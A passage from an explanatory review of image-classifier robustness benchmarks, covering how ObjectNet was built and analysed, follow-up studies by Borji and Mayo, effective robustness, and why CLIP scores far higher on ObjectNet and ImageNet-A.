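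The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, or 16 each on average. Validators looked at every one, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000. They removed the other 48% for reasons that partly overlap:

| Reason | Share of all photographs |
|---|---|
| The picture shows a screen | 23% |
| The worker was at a shared work site | 20% |
| Wrong room, a face or other private content | 10% |

Many workers who didn't own an object displayed a picture of it on a screen and photographed that. Barbu and colleagues removed these photographs because models recognise them very easily, probably because pictures on a screen resemble the web photographs the models learned from. The shared work sites each employ many Mechanical Turk workers. Photographs taken there would have shown the same few rooms repeatedly, when the backgrounds were meant to vary.

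Faces appeared in only 0.2% of the photographs and other private information in 0.03%, so nearly all of the last group showed objects in the wrong place.

Validators were told to reject a photograph only if it clearly broke the rules. A stricter check would have removed photographs of objects that are hard to make out, leaving mostly pictures that people find easy. The lenient check probably let some wrong labels through, but Barbu and colleagues argue that there can't be many, because workers tended to get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, which makes the unreliable ones easy to spot.

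### The ban on training and the red border

ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using its images to adjust a model's parameters for any reason. Companies and researchers may otherwise use it freely. Barbu and colleagues wanted to prevent fine-tuning, in which developers continue a model's training on a small number of pictures from a new dataset. The model can then learn that dataset's peculiarities, so its score no longer shows how well it would do on pictures from elsewhere.

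Test images can also get into training data by accident, when developers gather pictures from the web in bulk. This had already happened with ImageNet, which turned out to share images with a well-known collection of bird photographs. Barbu and colleagues therefore put a thin red border around every ObjectNet image and require anyone who posts one online to keep it. A developer who finds the border in a training set can trace the image with a reverse image search. Researchers must crop the border before testing a model. Barbu and colleagues describe it as one pixel wide, but according to the ObjectNet download page, the border in the original files is two pixels wide, so cropping only one pixel leaves a red line around each picture.

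The border only helps if developers look for it. Anyone who crops an image and reposts it removes the warning, and a developer with hundreds of millions of pictures would need a program to search for red edges.

### The first results

Barbu and colleagues tested six classifiers that were among the best of their time: AlexNet (2012), VGG-19 (2014), ResNet-152 (2016), Inception-v4 (2017), and NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L (both 2018). They call these classifiers "object detectors", although none locates objects in a picture. All six had trained on ImageNet, so the test covered only the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, which are slightly harder than the average ImageNet class.

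Top-1 and top-5 accuracy were both 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. ResNet-152 got 29% right with one guess. It recognised 60% to 80% of the plungers, safety pins and drills, but less than 5% of the French presses, pitchers and plates.

In 2019, newer models scored higher than older ones on both ObjectNet and ImageNet, but the gap between scores on the two tests showed no sign of closing. Models trained on far more data have since narrowed it considerably.

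People did much better, with seven annotators reaching an accuracy of about 95% in a preliminary test. The photographs they consistently got wrong mostly showed an unusual example of the object or a view that hid its shape. But the annotators had to name the objects in the scene, while a classifier has to pick the one object that the label refers to. So the 95% isn't a human top-1 score, though it is good evidence that people can identify most of the objects.

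### Whether the controls explain the drop

ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in many ways besides its three controls. Its pictures come from phones instead of the web, and they show ordinary belongings that nobody chose for their looks, in normal indoor light. Any of these differences could lower a model's accuracy. Barbu and colleagues could have measured the effect of the controls directly by having the same workers also photograph the same objects however they liked, but they didn't collect those pictures.

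They compared conditions within ObjectNet instead, using ResNet-152. For each class, they ranked the four rooms by accuracy, then averaged the accuracies for the best rooms across all classes, the second-best rooms, and so on. They did the same for rotations and viewpoints. They ranked the rooms separately for each class because a kitchen may make plates easier to recognize and pillows harder, and these effects would cancel in a comparison of all kitchen photographs with all bedroom photographs.

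Accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. Barbu and colleagues write that accuracy would have been fairly uniform across the conditions if the controls made no difference.

But ranking creates a gap even when the conditions make no difference. Suppose a model recognises 30% of plates in every room, and there are 41 photographs from each. By luck, it might get 15 right in the kitchen, 13 in the bedroom, 12 in the living room and 9 in the washroom. Accuracy is then 37% in the best room and 22% in the worst, a gap of 15 points. In another class, the washroom might score highest. Because the rooms are ranked separately for each class, these chance differences don't cancel out in the average.

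A rough calculation, which is not in the ObjectNet paper, shows how large this effect should be. The overlap classes have about 164 photographs each, or 41 per room. With an accuracy of 30%, the standard error for one room is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 41) ≈ 7.2 percentage points.

The highest and lowest of four such values differ by about 2.06 standard errors on average, so chance alone should give a gap of about 15 points.

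That figure is slightly too high, because the model's accuracy isn't 30% on every class, and luck matters less for classes that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. If accuracy varies between classes with a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected gap falls to about 13. The same calculation for viewpoint, with three options and 55 photographs for each, gives 9 to 10 points.

| Control | Gap expected from chance alone | Reported gap |
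|---|---|---|
| Background | 13 to 15 points | 15 points |
| Viewpoint | 9 to 10 points | 15 points |

The reported gap for background is therefore about as large as it would be if the room had no effect, though this doesn't prove that it had none. If chance and real differences are both roughly normally distributed, the real gap is the square root of the reported gap squared minus the chance gap squared. With a reported gap of 15 points and 13 points from chance, the real gap could be √(15² − 13²), or about 7 points. For viewpoint it could be about 11 or 12 points, so the evidence for a real effect is better there.

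Rotation is harder to judge. With 50 rotations, a class has only about three photographs of each. If the rotations were ranked by accuracy, the top one would have nearly every answer right and the bottom one would have none, so chance alone would produce a gap of something like 80 or 90 points. The reported 20 points must come from larger groups of rotations or from some other calculation, but Barbu and colleagues don't explain how they got the figure. They caution that some rotations are missing for some classes and that others have very few images.

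They also say that accuracy mostly returns to the level seen on ImageNet if only the better conditions are kept. This claim has the same weakness, because the better conditions include some that scored well by chance. The three gaps also seem too small to explain such a recovery. Each gap is the difference between the worst and best conditions, and a model's overall accuracy lies somewhere near the middle, so keeping only the best conditions should gain about half of each gap. If the three gains add up, the total is about 25 points, but the drop was 40 to 45.

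Ranking the conditions on half of the photographs and measuring accuracy on the other half would fix the ranking problem. A room that ranked first by luck would have no advantage in the second half, and any remaining gap would be real.

Separate experiments suggest that pose matters. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) reports that networks do worst on objects turned 90 degrees from their usual pose, whatever the axis. The evidence on background is more mixed. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), turning the background while the object stayed upright made weaker models somewhat less accurate but didn't affect the strongest ones. These experiments make the explanation by Barbu and colleagues more plausible, but they used other pictures, so they don't show how much of ObjectNet's drop of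 40 to 45 points it accounts for.

### Fine-tuning as a second argument

Barbu and colleagues made one exception to their own ban on training when they retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet photographs. They reasoned that if ObjectNet were hard only because its pictures have some peculiar look, the network should adapt after a few examples, but if the controls were responsible, a few examples shouldn't help much.

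| Training photographs per class | 113 overlap classes | All 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

(The figures are top-1 accuracy. An ImageNet network can't name the 200 new classes without further training, so the last column has no starting value.)

With eight photographs per class, accuracy on the overlap classes rose by 10 points. Barbu and colleagues compare this with Kornblith, Shlens and Le's survey of 11 other datasets, in which eight images per class raised accuracy by about 37 points.

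The comparison isn't quite fair. On the other datasets, the starting point seems to have been a network trained on one picture of each class, which had a lot to gain from seven more. The ResNet-152 had already trained on more than a thousand ImageNet photographs of each overlap class. Eight more could hardly improve its general ability to recognize a chair, though they could still help it adapt to how chairs look in ObjectNet.

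The results for all 313 classes are more convincing. Most of those classes were new to the network, and even after training on 64 examples of each, it got only 31% right. Some of the errors probably come from classes that look alike, since the list has separate entries for bath towels, bed sheets and dishrags. But ObjectNet clearly remains difficult after a small amount of extra training.

This still doesn't show that the controls cause the difficulty, because small objects and cluttered rooms would also remain difficult after a few examples. And because Barbu and colleagues retrained only the last layer, the network could reweight the features it already had but couldn't learn new ones, such as features for the underside of a chair. Retraining the whole network might have brought larger gains.

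### Cropping to the object

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, suspected that part of the drop came from showing whole rooms to networks trained on pictures of single objects. Each photograph has only one label, so a network that names another visible object gets no credit. Top-5 accuracy only partly solves this, because a network can use all five guesses on other things in the room.

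To test this, Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the overlap classes. Where several objects of the same class stood together, such as chairs around a table, he tried to include them all. He then tested six networks on the whole photographs and on the contents of the boxes alone. Three of the six, AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, were also in the original test.

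Borji's networks were about 20 to 30 points more accurate on the boxes than on the whole photographs. The improvement was only 10 to 15 points over the results that Barbu and colleagues had published for whole photographs, because Borji's networks did worse on those than theirs. He suggests that the original test may have used test-time augmentation, which combines a network's predictions for several altered copies of a picture, but he couldn't check because the code wasn't available.

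The 20-to-30-point figure is the better measure of the effect of cropping, because it compares the same networks under the same procedure. The smaller figure is more useful for estimating the remaining gap. If cropping recovers 10 to 15 of the 40 to 45 points, 25 to 35 are left. Even in Borji's best case, where the boxes add a full 30 points under the original procedure, at least 15 points remain. He concludes that ObjectNet is still much harder than ImageNet and remains a good test. *ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020), his first version of the analysis, came to the same conclusion.

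The remaining gap may be somewhat larger than this, because Borji cropped the ObjectNet photographs but not the ImageNet ones. Cropping those too could have raised the ImageNet scores.

Some classes gained far more than others. Average accuracy on bananas rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. Safety pins were the easiest class for nearly all the networks, with or without the box. Most of these photographs show a single pin in someone's hand, which keeps the pin at about the same distance from the camera.

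Cropping removes background, enlarges the object, and indicates which of several objects the label refers to. Borji didn't separate these effects, though Li and colleagues partly did for ImageNet-A. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, replacing the background with plain grey made most models less accurate and helped only the best ones. This replacement leaves the object the same size, so much of Borji's gain may come from enlarging it. However, a plain grey background is itself unusual, which could have lowered the scores.

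Borji and the makers of ObjectNet also disagree about how cluttered the photographs are. Barbu and colleagues say the objects are well centred and rarely hidden, and the backgrounds are often not very cluttered. They consider the set easier than ImageNet in these respects. Borji thinks ObjectNet has more objects per picture than ImageNet, but admits in the first version of his paper that he hadn't counted them. The large gain from cropping fits his view better, though small objects in tidy rooms would also produce it.

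Isolating the object helps even when a network is trained and tested on the same kind of picture, so the networks probably did better on the boxes for reasons beyond their resemblance to ImageNet. Borji tested this with COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined the objects. He fine-tuned three ResNet-18s on 700 pictures from ten classes and tested each on the kind of picture it had trained on. The one with whole pictures got 66.9% right, the one with boxes 78%, and the one with objects cut out along their outlines 80.3%. The test used only 300 pictures, so the small difference between boxes and outlines could easily be chance.

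Object detectors also do badly on ObjectNet. Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, tested two detectors trained on COCO on 5,875 ObjectNet photographs from 29 classes that the two datasets share. EfficientDet's average precision fell from 51.2 on COCO to 23.9 on ObjectNet, and DetectoRS's fell from 49.1 to 20.3.

These drops probably overstate the problem. Borji marked only one object in each photograph, so a detector that correctly found a second object, such as a book next to the marked laptop, would apparently have lost points for it. The two sets also contain different mixes of classes.

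### How hard the photographs are for people

While drawing the boxes, Borji came across many photographs that he found hard to recognize. Hands covered socks and shovels, dim light hid a printer, and he could identify one pet food container only by reading its label. A few of the dataset's own labels were wrong. He concludes that a large number of ObjectNet's images are hard even for people, but he didn't count them or test anyone. If he is right, part of the models' drop in accuracy is due to photographs that people would also find hard.

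In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) measured the difficulty directly, by how long people need to see a photograph before they can recognise the object in it. Several of the researchers, including Mayo and Barbu, had also built ObjectNet.

They chose 50 classes that ObjectNet and ImageNet share and took 50 photographs per class from each set, 5,000 in all. They cropped every photograph to a square around the object. Online participants looked at a cross for half a second and then saw a photograph for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A scrambled image followed, for the same reason as the noise in the cue-conflict trials. The participants then chose one of 50 written class names, with no time limit.

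Each photograph had 42 viewers, seven for each duration, and no viewer was supposed to see it twice. After removing 229 photographs with wrong labels, bad crops or repeated viewers, Mayo and colleagues had 200,382 answers from 2,647 people on 4,771 photographs.

They defined a photograph's minimum viewing time as the shortest duration at which most viewers named the object correctly. If most people fail at 50 milliseconds but succeed at 100, the minimum viewing time is 100 milliseconds. They also scored each photograph's difficulty as the number of wrong answers out of 42.

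The scores for ImageNet and ObjectNet had almost the same distribution. Most photographs in both sets were easy, and people were about equally accurate on each. Mayo and colleagues estimate that nearly 90% of a model's score on either set comes from images that people find easy.

The online figures are somewhat noisy because people used their own screens and could be distracted. Mayo and colleagues therefore brought 12 people into a laboratory and showed them 200 of the photographs on a fast monitor. When each photograph appeared for 17 milliseconds, these participants were only half as accurate as the online ones, probably because many home screens show a picture for longer than intended. With 10 seconds, they got nearly everything right and scored about 10 points higher than the online participants.

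Models were much less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, even on these crops. A ResNet-50 adapted to the 50 classes correctly classified 87.1% of the ImageNet photographs and 60.0% of the ObjectNet ones. The table divides the photographs by how long people needed to see them.

| Minimum viewing time | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | ResNet-50 on ObjectNet | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 94.4% | 80.3% | 14.1 |
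| 50 ms | 95.5% | 79.7% | 15.8 |
| 100 ms | 85.2% | 62.9% | 22.3 |
| 150 ms | 84.7% | 53.3% | 31.4 |
| 250 ms | 79.6% | 44.8% | 34.8 |
| 10 s | 64.7% | 27.0% | 37.7 |

Each row compares photographs that are about equally hard for people, and the network is less accurate on ObjectNet in every row. The gap is 14 points even for photographs that people needed only 17 milliseconds to recognize, and it widens as the photographs get harder. The drop therefore can't be explained entirely by how hard the photographs are for people.

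Cropping removes most of the room, yet the table still shows an overall gap of 27 points. For ResNet-152 the gap is 26 points, at the low end of the 25 to 35 that remained in Borji's analysis. Something about the objects themselves must cause most of the gap, such as their rotation, the viewpoint, or people owning more unusual objects than they post online. The experiment can't separate these causes.

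The claim that ObjectNet is no harder for people is less secure, because Mayo and colleagues chose photographs from the two sets differently. They took every ImageNet validation photograph of the 50 classes, but drew the ObjectNet photographs at random from only those in which the object was centred and clear after cropping. That would have left out many of the dim and half-hidden objects that Borji describes. The cropping also meant that people didn't have to find the object in a cluttered room.

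The results show that clear, cropped ObjectNet photographs are about as easy for people as cropped ImageNet photographs. In *Growing ObjectNet*, Mayo, Lu and colleagues (2022) cite an earlier stage of the same experiment to state that ObjectNet as a whole isn't significantly harder for people. That may be true, but testing it would require showing people a random sample of uncropped ObjectNet photographs and asking them for a single label for each.

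The selection removed difficult photographs only from ObjectNet, so it should make the models' gap look smaller. The finding that models do much worse than people on the set is therefore fairly reliable.

It is less clear what makes a photograph hard for people. The photographs that people needed to view for longer were also harder for a ResNet-50, which learned to classify them later in training, and smaller changes to their pixels were enough to make it misclassify them. But when Mayo and colleagues compared viewing times with existing human notes on 16 properties of the ImageNet photographs, including pose, background and size, they found no clear relation. The hard photographs mostly seemed to show examples that were unusual for their class, but in different ways.

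## How web-trained models changed the scores

Nearly all the classifiers described so far were trained only on ImageNet. In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. It did far better on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet than ImageNet-trained models with the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, and researchers have argued about why ever since. Most of them measure the improvement using effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues defined in 2020.

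### Effective robustness

A model that improves on ordinary ImageNet photographs usually improves on unfamiliar ones too, so a higher score on ObjectNet may reflect nothing more than general progress. Taori and colleagues wanted to know whether a model does better than its ImageNet accuracy would lead one to expect. They call the surplus effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on ordinary photographs, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted set. The function β gives the usual accuracy on the shifted set for models with that acc₁. When a shifted set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, as ObjectNet does, acc₁ is the accuracy on those classes alone.

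β comes from a straight line fitted to a plot of 78 ordinary ImageNet models, with one accuracy on each axis. Both axes use a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with ln(p / (1 − p)). This stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 98% to 99% covers more distance than going from 50% to 51%.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the fitted line is

logit(acc₂) = logit(acc₁) − 2.

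A model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet has a logit of ln(0.76 / 0.24) ≈ 1.15. The line predicts a logit of 1.15 − 2 = −0.85 on the shifted set, which converts back to an accuracy of 30%. If the model gets 45%, it beats the prediction by 15 points, which is its effective robustness. A second model that also gets 45% on the shifted set, but 86% on ImageNet, has an effective robustness of roughly zero because the line predicts about 45% for it.

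A training method can raise ρ by making a model worse on ordinary photographs, so a high ρ alone doesn't make a model useful. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in acc₂ that a method brings. The two measures can have opposite signs. In one test, models had to stay correct on the worst of several neighbouring video frames. Adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the line, but ResNet-50s trained this way were 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary ResNet-50s.

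### Few models rose above the line

Taori and colleagues ran their 204 models in 213 test settings, including seven natural shifts, which use unaltered images. Besides the 78 ordinary models, they list 86 trained or built to be robust and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet. (These groups add up to 194, and the main text doesn't account for the other ten.)

For ordinary models, ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted test sets well. The linear fit has an r² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit) on ObjectNet and 1.00, after rounding, on ImageNetV2, a test set made by repeating ImageNet's own collection procedure. ImageNet-A is the exception because its line bends at the accuracy of a ResNet-50, which makes effective robustness harder to interpret there.

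Most attempts to make models robust did not raise their accuracy on unfamiliar images above the level predicted by their ImageNet accuracy. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main exceptions had trained on far more data, and even these exceeded it only slightly. The figures below appear to be for ImageNetV2.

| Model | Training data | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 2.1 points |
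| Several ResNeXts | 1 billion Instagram images | 1.5 points |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million images held by Google | 1.1 points |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.23 points |

The last two rows suggest that a large collection doesn't necessarily help. Taori and colleagues also trained models on subsets of ImageNet, some with as little as 1/32 of the images and others with only 500, 250 or 125 of the classes. These models were less accurate but stayed on the same line. More photographs of the same kind therefore seem to raise accuracy without raising effective robustness, at least up to the size of ImageNet. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that much larger sets might be needed before there is a benefit.

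"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" concluded that only more varied training data helped on several natural shifts, that the effect was small and inconsistent, and that reliable performance on real photographs would probably require new algorithms. CLIP appeared within a year with both new data and a new training method, so it has been hard to tell which of the two mattered.

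### What CLIP scored

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network. It was trained to predict which of 32,768 randomly sampled pieces of text had accompanied an image on the web. To classify a photograph, a user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP selects the one that best fits the image.

CLIP can perform zero-shot classification, meaning that it needs no labelled training examples for the task. In its announcement of the model, OpenAI reported that CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training photographs.

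In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared the best CLIP model with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy. They also tested CLIP with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the output of the unchanged image network using ImageNet's labelled photographs.

| | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
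|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet | 76.2% | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2% | 77.2% | 72.3% |
| CLIP, linear probe | 85.4% | 75.3% | 66.2% |

(All figures are top-1 accuracy.)

CLIP scores about 40 points higher on ObjectNet than a model that does equally well on ordinary photographs. No model in the earlier comparison had shown a gain nearly that large.

CLIP's lead on ImageNet-A is even larger, at more than 74 points, but the filtering accounts for part of it, because a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet makes many of the same mistakes as the ResNet-50 used to filter the images. CLIP learned from different images with a different method, so its mistakes probably overlap less with the ResNet-50's. Nobody filtered ObjectNet against a model, so the 40-point lead there is a better measure of progress.

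CLIP probably still does worse on ImageNet-A than on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, even though its 77.2% is slightly higher than its ImageNet score. Those classes are easier to tell apart than ImageNet's full 1,000, and classifiers usually get at least 90% on ordinary photographs of them.

The human estimates, about 90% for ImageNet-A and 95% for ObjectNet, are higher than these CLIP scores from 2021, though later web-trained models have done better than CLIP on both sets. The human estimates are rough and come from small groups. A model that reaches 90% on ImageNet-A has matched the estimate for a few well-prepared people, which doesn't show that it matches people in general.

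The linear probe, whose final classifier was trained on ImageNet, scored 9.2 points higher than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet itself, but 1.9 points lower on ImageNet-A and 6.1 lower on ObjectNet. OpenAI reports that, averaged over seven shifted test sets, the probe did no better than zero-shot CLIP. OpenAI compares ordinary ImageNet models to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past years' questions.

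Both versions used the same image network, so the difference must come from the last step, the classifier. The simplest explanation is that the new classifier learned shortcuts, which are features that predict the labels in ImageNet photographs but not elsewhere. If so, tuning the classifier to ImageNet can reduce accuracy even when the network contains the information needed to recognise an unusual chair.

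### Captions, training method or data

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) list five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the text descriptions used in testing, and the contrastive training method, which teaches a network to match related items and separate unrelated ones.

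Fang and colleagues tested the effect of captions by adding them to ImageNet. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, so the researchers recovered the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags. They found text for 463,622 training photographs, about a third of the total, and in 94% of cases it included the class name. They then trained one network to match the photographs with their captions, as CLIP does, and another of the same design to predict the usual class labels.

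Models trained on the same images with and without captions fell on roughly the same trend line, so captions added no effective robustness. Neither kind of model came near the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

Half a million captions may be too few to teach a network much about language. To partly address this, Fang and colleagues started from the text network of OpenAI's trained CLIP model, which had learned from all 400 million captions. The new image network became more accurate but no more robust. However, the models in these experiments were weak: the best one trained only on the Flickr captions got 31.5% on ImageNet and 9.1% on ObjectNet. An advantage that appears only in much stronger models could therefore have gone unnoticed.

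The researchers also ran the opposite test, keeping the web images and removing almost all of the language. The images came from YFCC-15M, a collection of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. CLIP models trained on this collection are more robust than ImageNet-trained models, though far less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP models.

Fang and colleagues started with a network that had trained on the images alone, by learning to match altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. If a caption contained exactly one, they used it as the label and discarded the rest of the text. This gave them 1.7 million labelled photographs, which they used to train an ordinary classifier.

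| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then labels found in captions | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The strongest evidence comes from the classifier without a language model, which came within about two points of CLIP on both measures and had similar effective robustness. Replacing captions with labels made little difference, but replacing ImageNet photographs with YFCC photographs moved models off the line.

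The evidence was also weak for the other possible explanations of CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred variations of the text descriptions, including random words around the class name. Some raised effective robustness, but only by making CLIP less accurate, and mixing its answers with random guesses had the same effect. Models trained with contrastive methods on ImageNet alone gained little or no robustness. Fang and colleagues also rule out the number of images as the cause, based on the earlier experiments with parts of ImageNet. That argument is weaker because those experiments didn't include datasets hundreds of times larger than ImageNet.

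"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" concludes that a more diverse training distribution is the main cause of the models' robustness gains. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers train on huge numbers of varied images without paying anyone to label them.

Fang and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence for the importance of the training images than for the importance of their diversity. YFCC differs from ImageNet in many respects, and the researchers didn't vary diversity alone. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still calls the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question, because CLIP differs from typical models in its loss function, training data and use of captions.

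Better network designs explain part of the rise on ImageNet-A, where EfficientNet-B7 scored well above ResNet-50 without any web images. But design doesn't seem to explain CLIP's lead, because Radford and colleagues found that neither the architecture nor the size of their CLIP models affected effective robustness.

More recently, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, tested ConvNeXt-V2, a much newer design than ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet. It scored about 84% on ImageNet, well above zero-shot CLIP, but only 23% to 25% on ImageNet-A and 40% to 43% on ObjectNet, depending on which half of the classes they tested. The 2021 CLIP scored about 50 points higher on ImageNet-A and 30 points higher on ObjectNet.

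### Similar pictures and leaked ones

If the training images are responsible, their variety might teach a network what a chair looks like in general, so that it recognises chairs in positions it has never seen. Alternatively, a collection of 400 million images might include many chairs in the same positions as those in the test photographs. In that case the photographs are no longer unfamiliar, and a high score reflects wide coverage more than an ability to generalise.

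Fang and colleagues' results fit either explanation. YFCC comes from Flickr, which is also a source of ImageNet-A, so a network trained on it sees more varied images and also images more like some of the test photographs.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the second explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They took LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and removed the pictures most like the test images, so that the rest would be no more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's training photographs are. CLIP models trained on the remaining pictures lost accuracy on some test sets but stayed accurate overall. Close matches therefore explain some of the advantage but not most of it. This conclusion depends on how well a computed similarity score captures what makes a picture useful for learning, and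 a picture can be useful without looking much like the test image.

Leakage is the extreme case, in which the test photograph itself is in the training data. It is worse for a web-trained model because the photograph's caption often names the object, so the model may have trained on both the image and its correct label.

Found photographs can leak into training data more easily than commissioned ones because they were public before they became part of a test, and those in ImageNet-A already had labels or tags. A developer who gathers captioned images from the web may well collect the same files without ever downloading ImageNet-A. To keep the test images out of the training data, the developer has to remove resized, cropped and reposted versions as well as the official copies. People who photograph a dragonfly also tend to take several shots, and a search for exact copies would miss the similar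 ones.

Barbu and colleagues paid workers to take new photographs for ObjectNet. The photographs went straight from a phone app to the researchers, so they could leak into training data only after the dataset came out. Radford and colleagues point out that ObjectNet can't overlap with CLIP's training data, because the photographs are newer than the training set. Leakage therefore can't account for any of CLIP's 40-point lead on ObjectNet.

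CLIP's developers also used a program that detects near-copies to search 35 datasets for images that appeared in the training data. They compared CLIP's accuracy on each full dataset with its accuracy after removing the copies the program found. The difference was rarely more than 0.1 percentage points. The program can miss copies, and removing images may make a test slightly easier or harder, but these errors would have to be very large to explain the scores on ImageNet-A.

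These reassurances apply to only one model. ObjectNet has been online since 2019, so newer training collections may contain its images. Keeping them out now depends on developers respecting the ban on training with ObjectNet and searching their training data for the red border that marks its images. ImageNet-A has no such marking, and anyone interpreting a recent model's score on it needs to know whether the developers searched for copies.

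Web training images that resemble the test images without being copies are less of a concern for ObjectNet than for ImageNet-A, because few people post pictures of things in odd positions. But the web does contain many plain snapshots of household objects, for instance in second-hand listings, and these resemble ObjectNet's images more than ImageNet's photographs do. Some of CLIP's advantage may come from such pictures. That would be a good way for a model to improve, but it wouldn't prove that the model can handle any new kind of photograph.

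### What researchers use the sets for in 2026

Much current research is still on models trained only on ImageNet. These models are easy to compare, many are freely available, and their training photographs are known. Both test sets remain hard for them.

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, use the sets to check a method for ranking models without any shifted photographs. Their idea is that a good classifier should give similar outputs for two pictures of the same class and different outputs for pictures of different classes. They feed each model 2,000 pairs of ImageNet validation photographs of each kind and compute

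STAMP = 1 − SV / AV,

where SV is the average squared distance between the two outputs for same-class pairs and AV the average for different-class pairs. If SV were 0.3 and AV 1.2, the score would be 0.75. A model that treated both kinds of pair alike would score 0. Before comparing outputs, they adjust each model's confidence on separate ImageNet photographs, because some designs give much more extreme probabilities than others.

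Mahbub and Biswas then ranked 27 ImageNet models by this score and by their actual accuracy on the shifted sets. The rank correlation was 0.984 for ObjectNet and 0.928 for ImageNet-A, where 1 means the same order. Models with high ImageNet accuracy tend to do well on shifted sets anyway, but the correlations were still 0.949 and 0.755 with ImageNet accuracy held constant. The score therefore seems to add information beyond ImageNet accuracy, especially for ObjectNet.

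These are correlations between rankings, so a model at the top of the list may still get most of the photographs wrong. All 27 models also had classifiers for ImageNet's classes, so the method may not work as well for zero-shot models. But the study needed test sets on which ImageNet models differ, and ObjectNet and ImageNet-A still provide them.

ImageNet-A is less helpful for comparing weaker models. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, tested twelve ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, each with a linear classifier on top. The models scored 66.5% to 75.1% on ImageNet but only 1.1% to 3.3% on ImageNet-A. OBoW, the best on ImageNet-A, ranked seventh on ImageNet. With 7,500 photographs, a two-point difference is too large to be due to chance in which pictures were chosen, but a model that gets 3.3% right is hardly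 more useful than one that gets 1.1%.

Elisha and colleagues use the sets to test whether fine-tuning can shift a model's attention from the background to the object. A language model lists visible features for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird, and another program marks those features in the training photographs. The researchers then compute which parts of a photograph contributed most to the classifier's answer, and adjust the classifier so that these parts match the marked features. A second term in the training objective keeps the classifier's answers close to its original ones. The method needs only 1,500 ImageNet photographs, three for each of 500 classes, and no pictures from either test set.

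| ViT-B, a vision transformer | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.53% | 16.09% | 35.12% |
| Fine-tuned with outlines of whole objects | 80.25% | 24.12% | 41.70% |
| Fine-tuned with marked features | 82.57% | 26.05% | 42.29% |

Most of the improvement appears with plain outlines of the objects, and finer features add only a little, so the gain probably comes from relying less on the background. Li and colleagues likewise found that backgrounds cause many of the errors on ImageNet-A. Classes left out of the fine-tuning improved about as much as those included, which suggests that the models learned a general approach rather than facts about particular classes.

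The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the paper gives different scores for what appears to be the same fine-tuned model. Other tables list 24.11% or 27.76% on ImageNet-A, and 54.28% on ObjectNet. Whichever scores are right, the model is still far less accurate on both test sets than CLIP was in 2021.

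## What each set cost to make

Researchers who propose a new test set sometimes describe older ones as slow and expensive to collect. In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) call the collection of ObjectNet "time-consuming and resource-intensive" and offer computer-generated images as a cheaper alternative. The only figure they give to support this is the number of workers, 5,982. They criticise ImageNet-A for being limited to pictures that exist on the web, not for the effort of collecting them, and they count Stylized-ImageNet among the synthetic sets that avoid the cost of manual collection.

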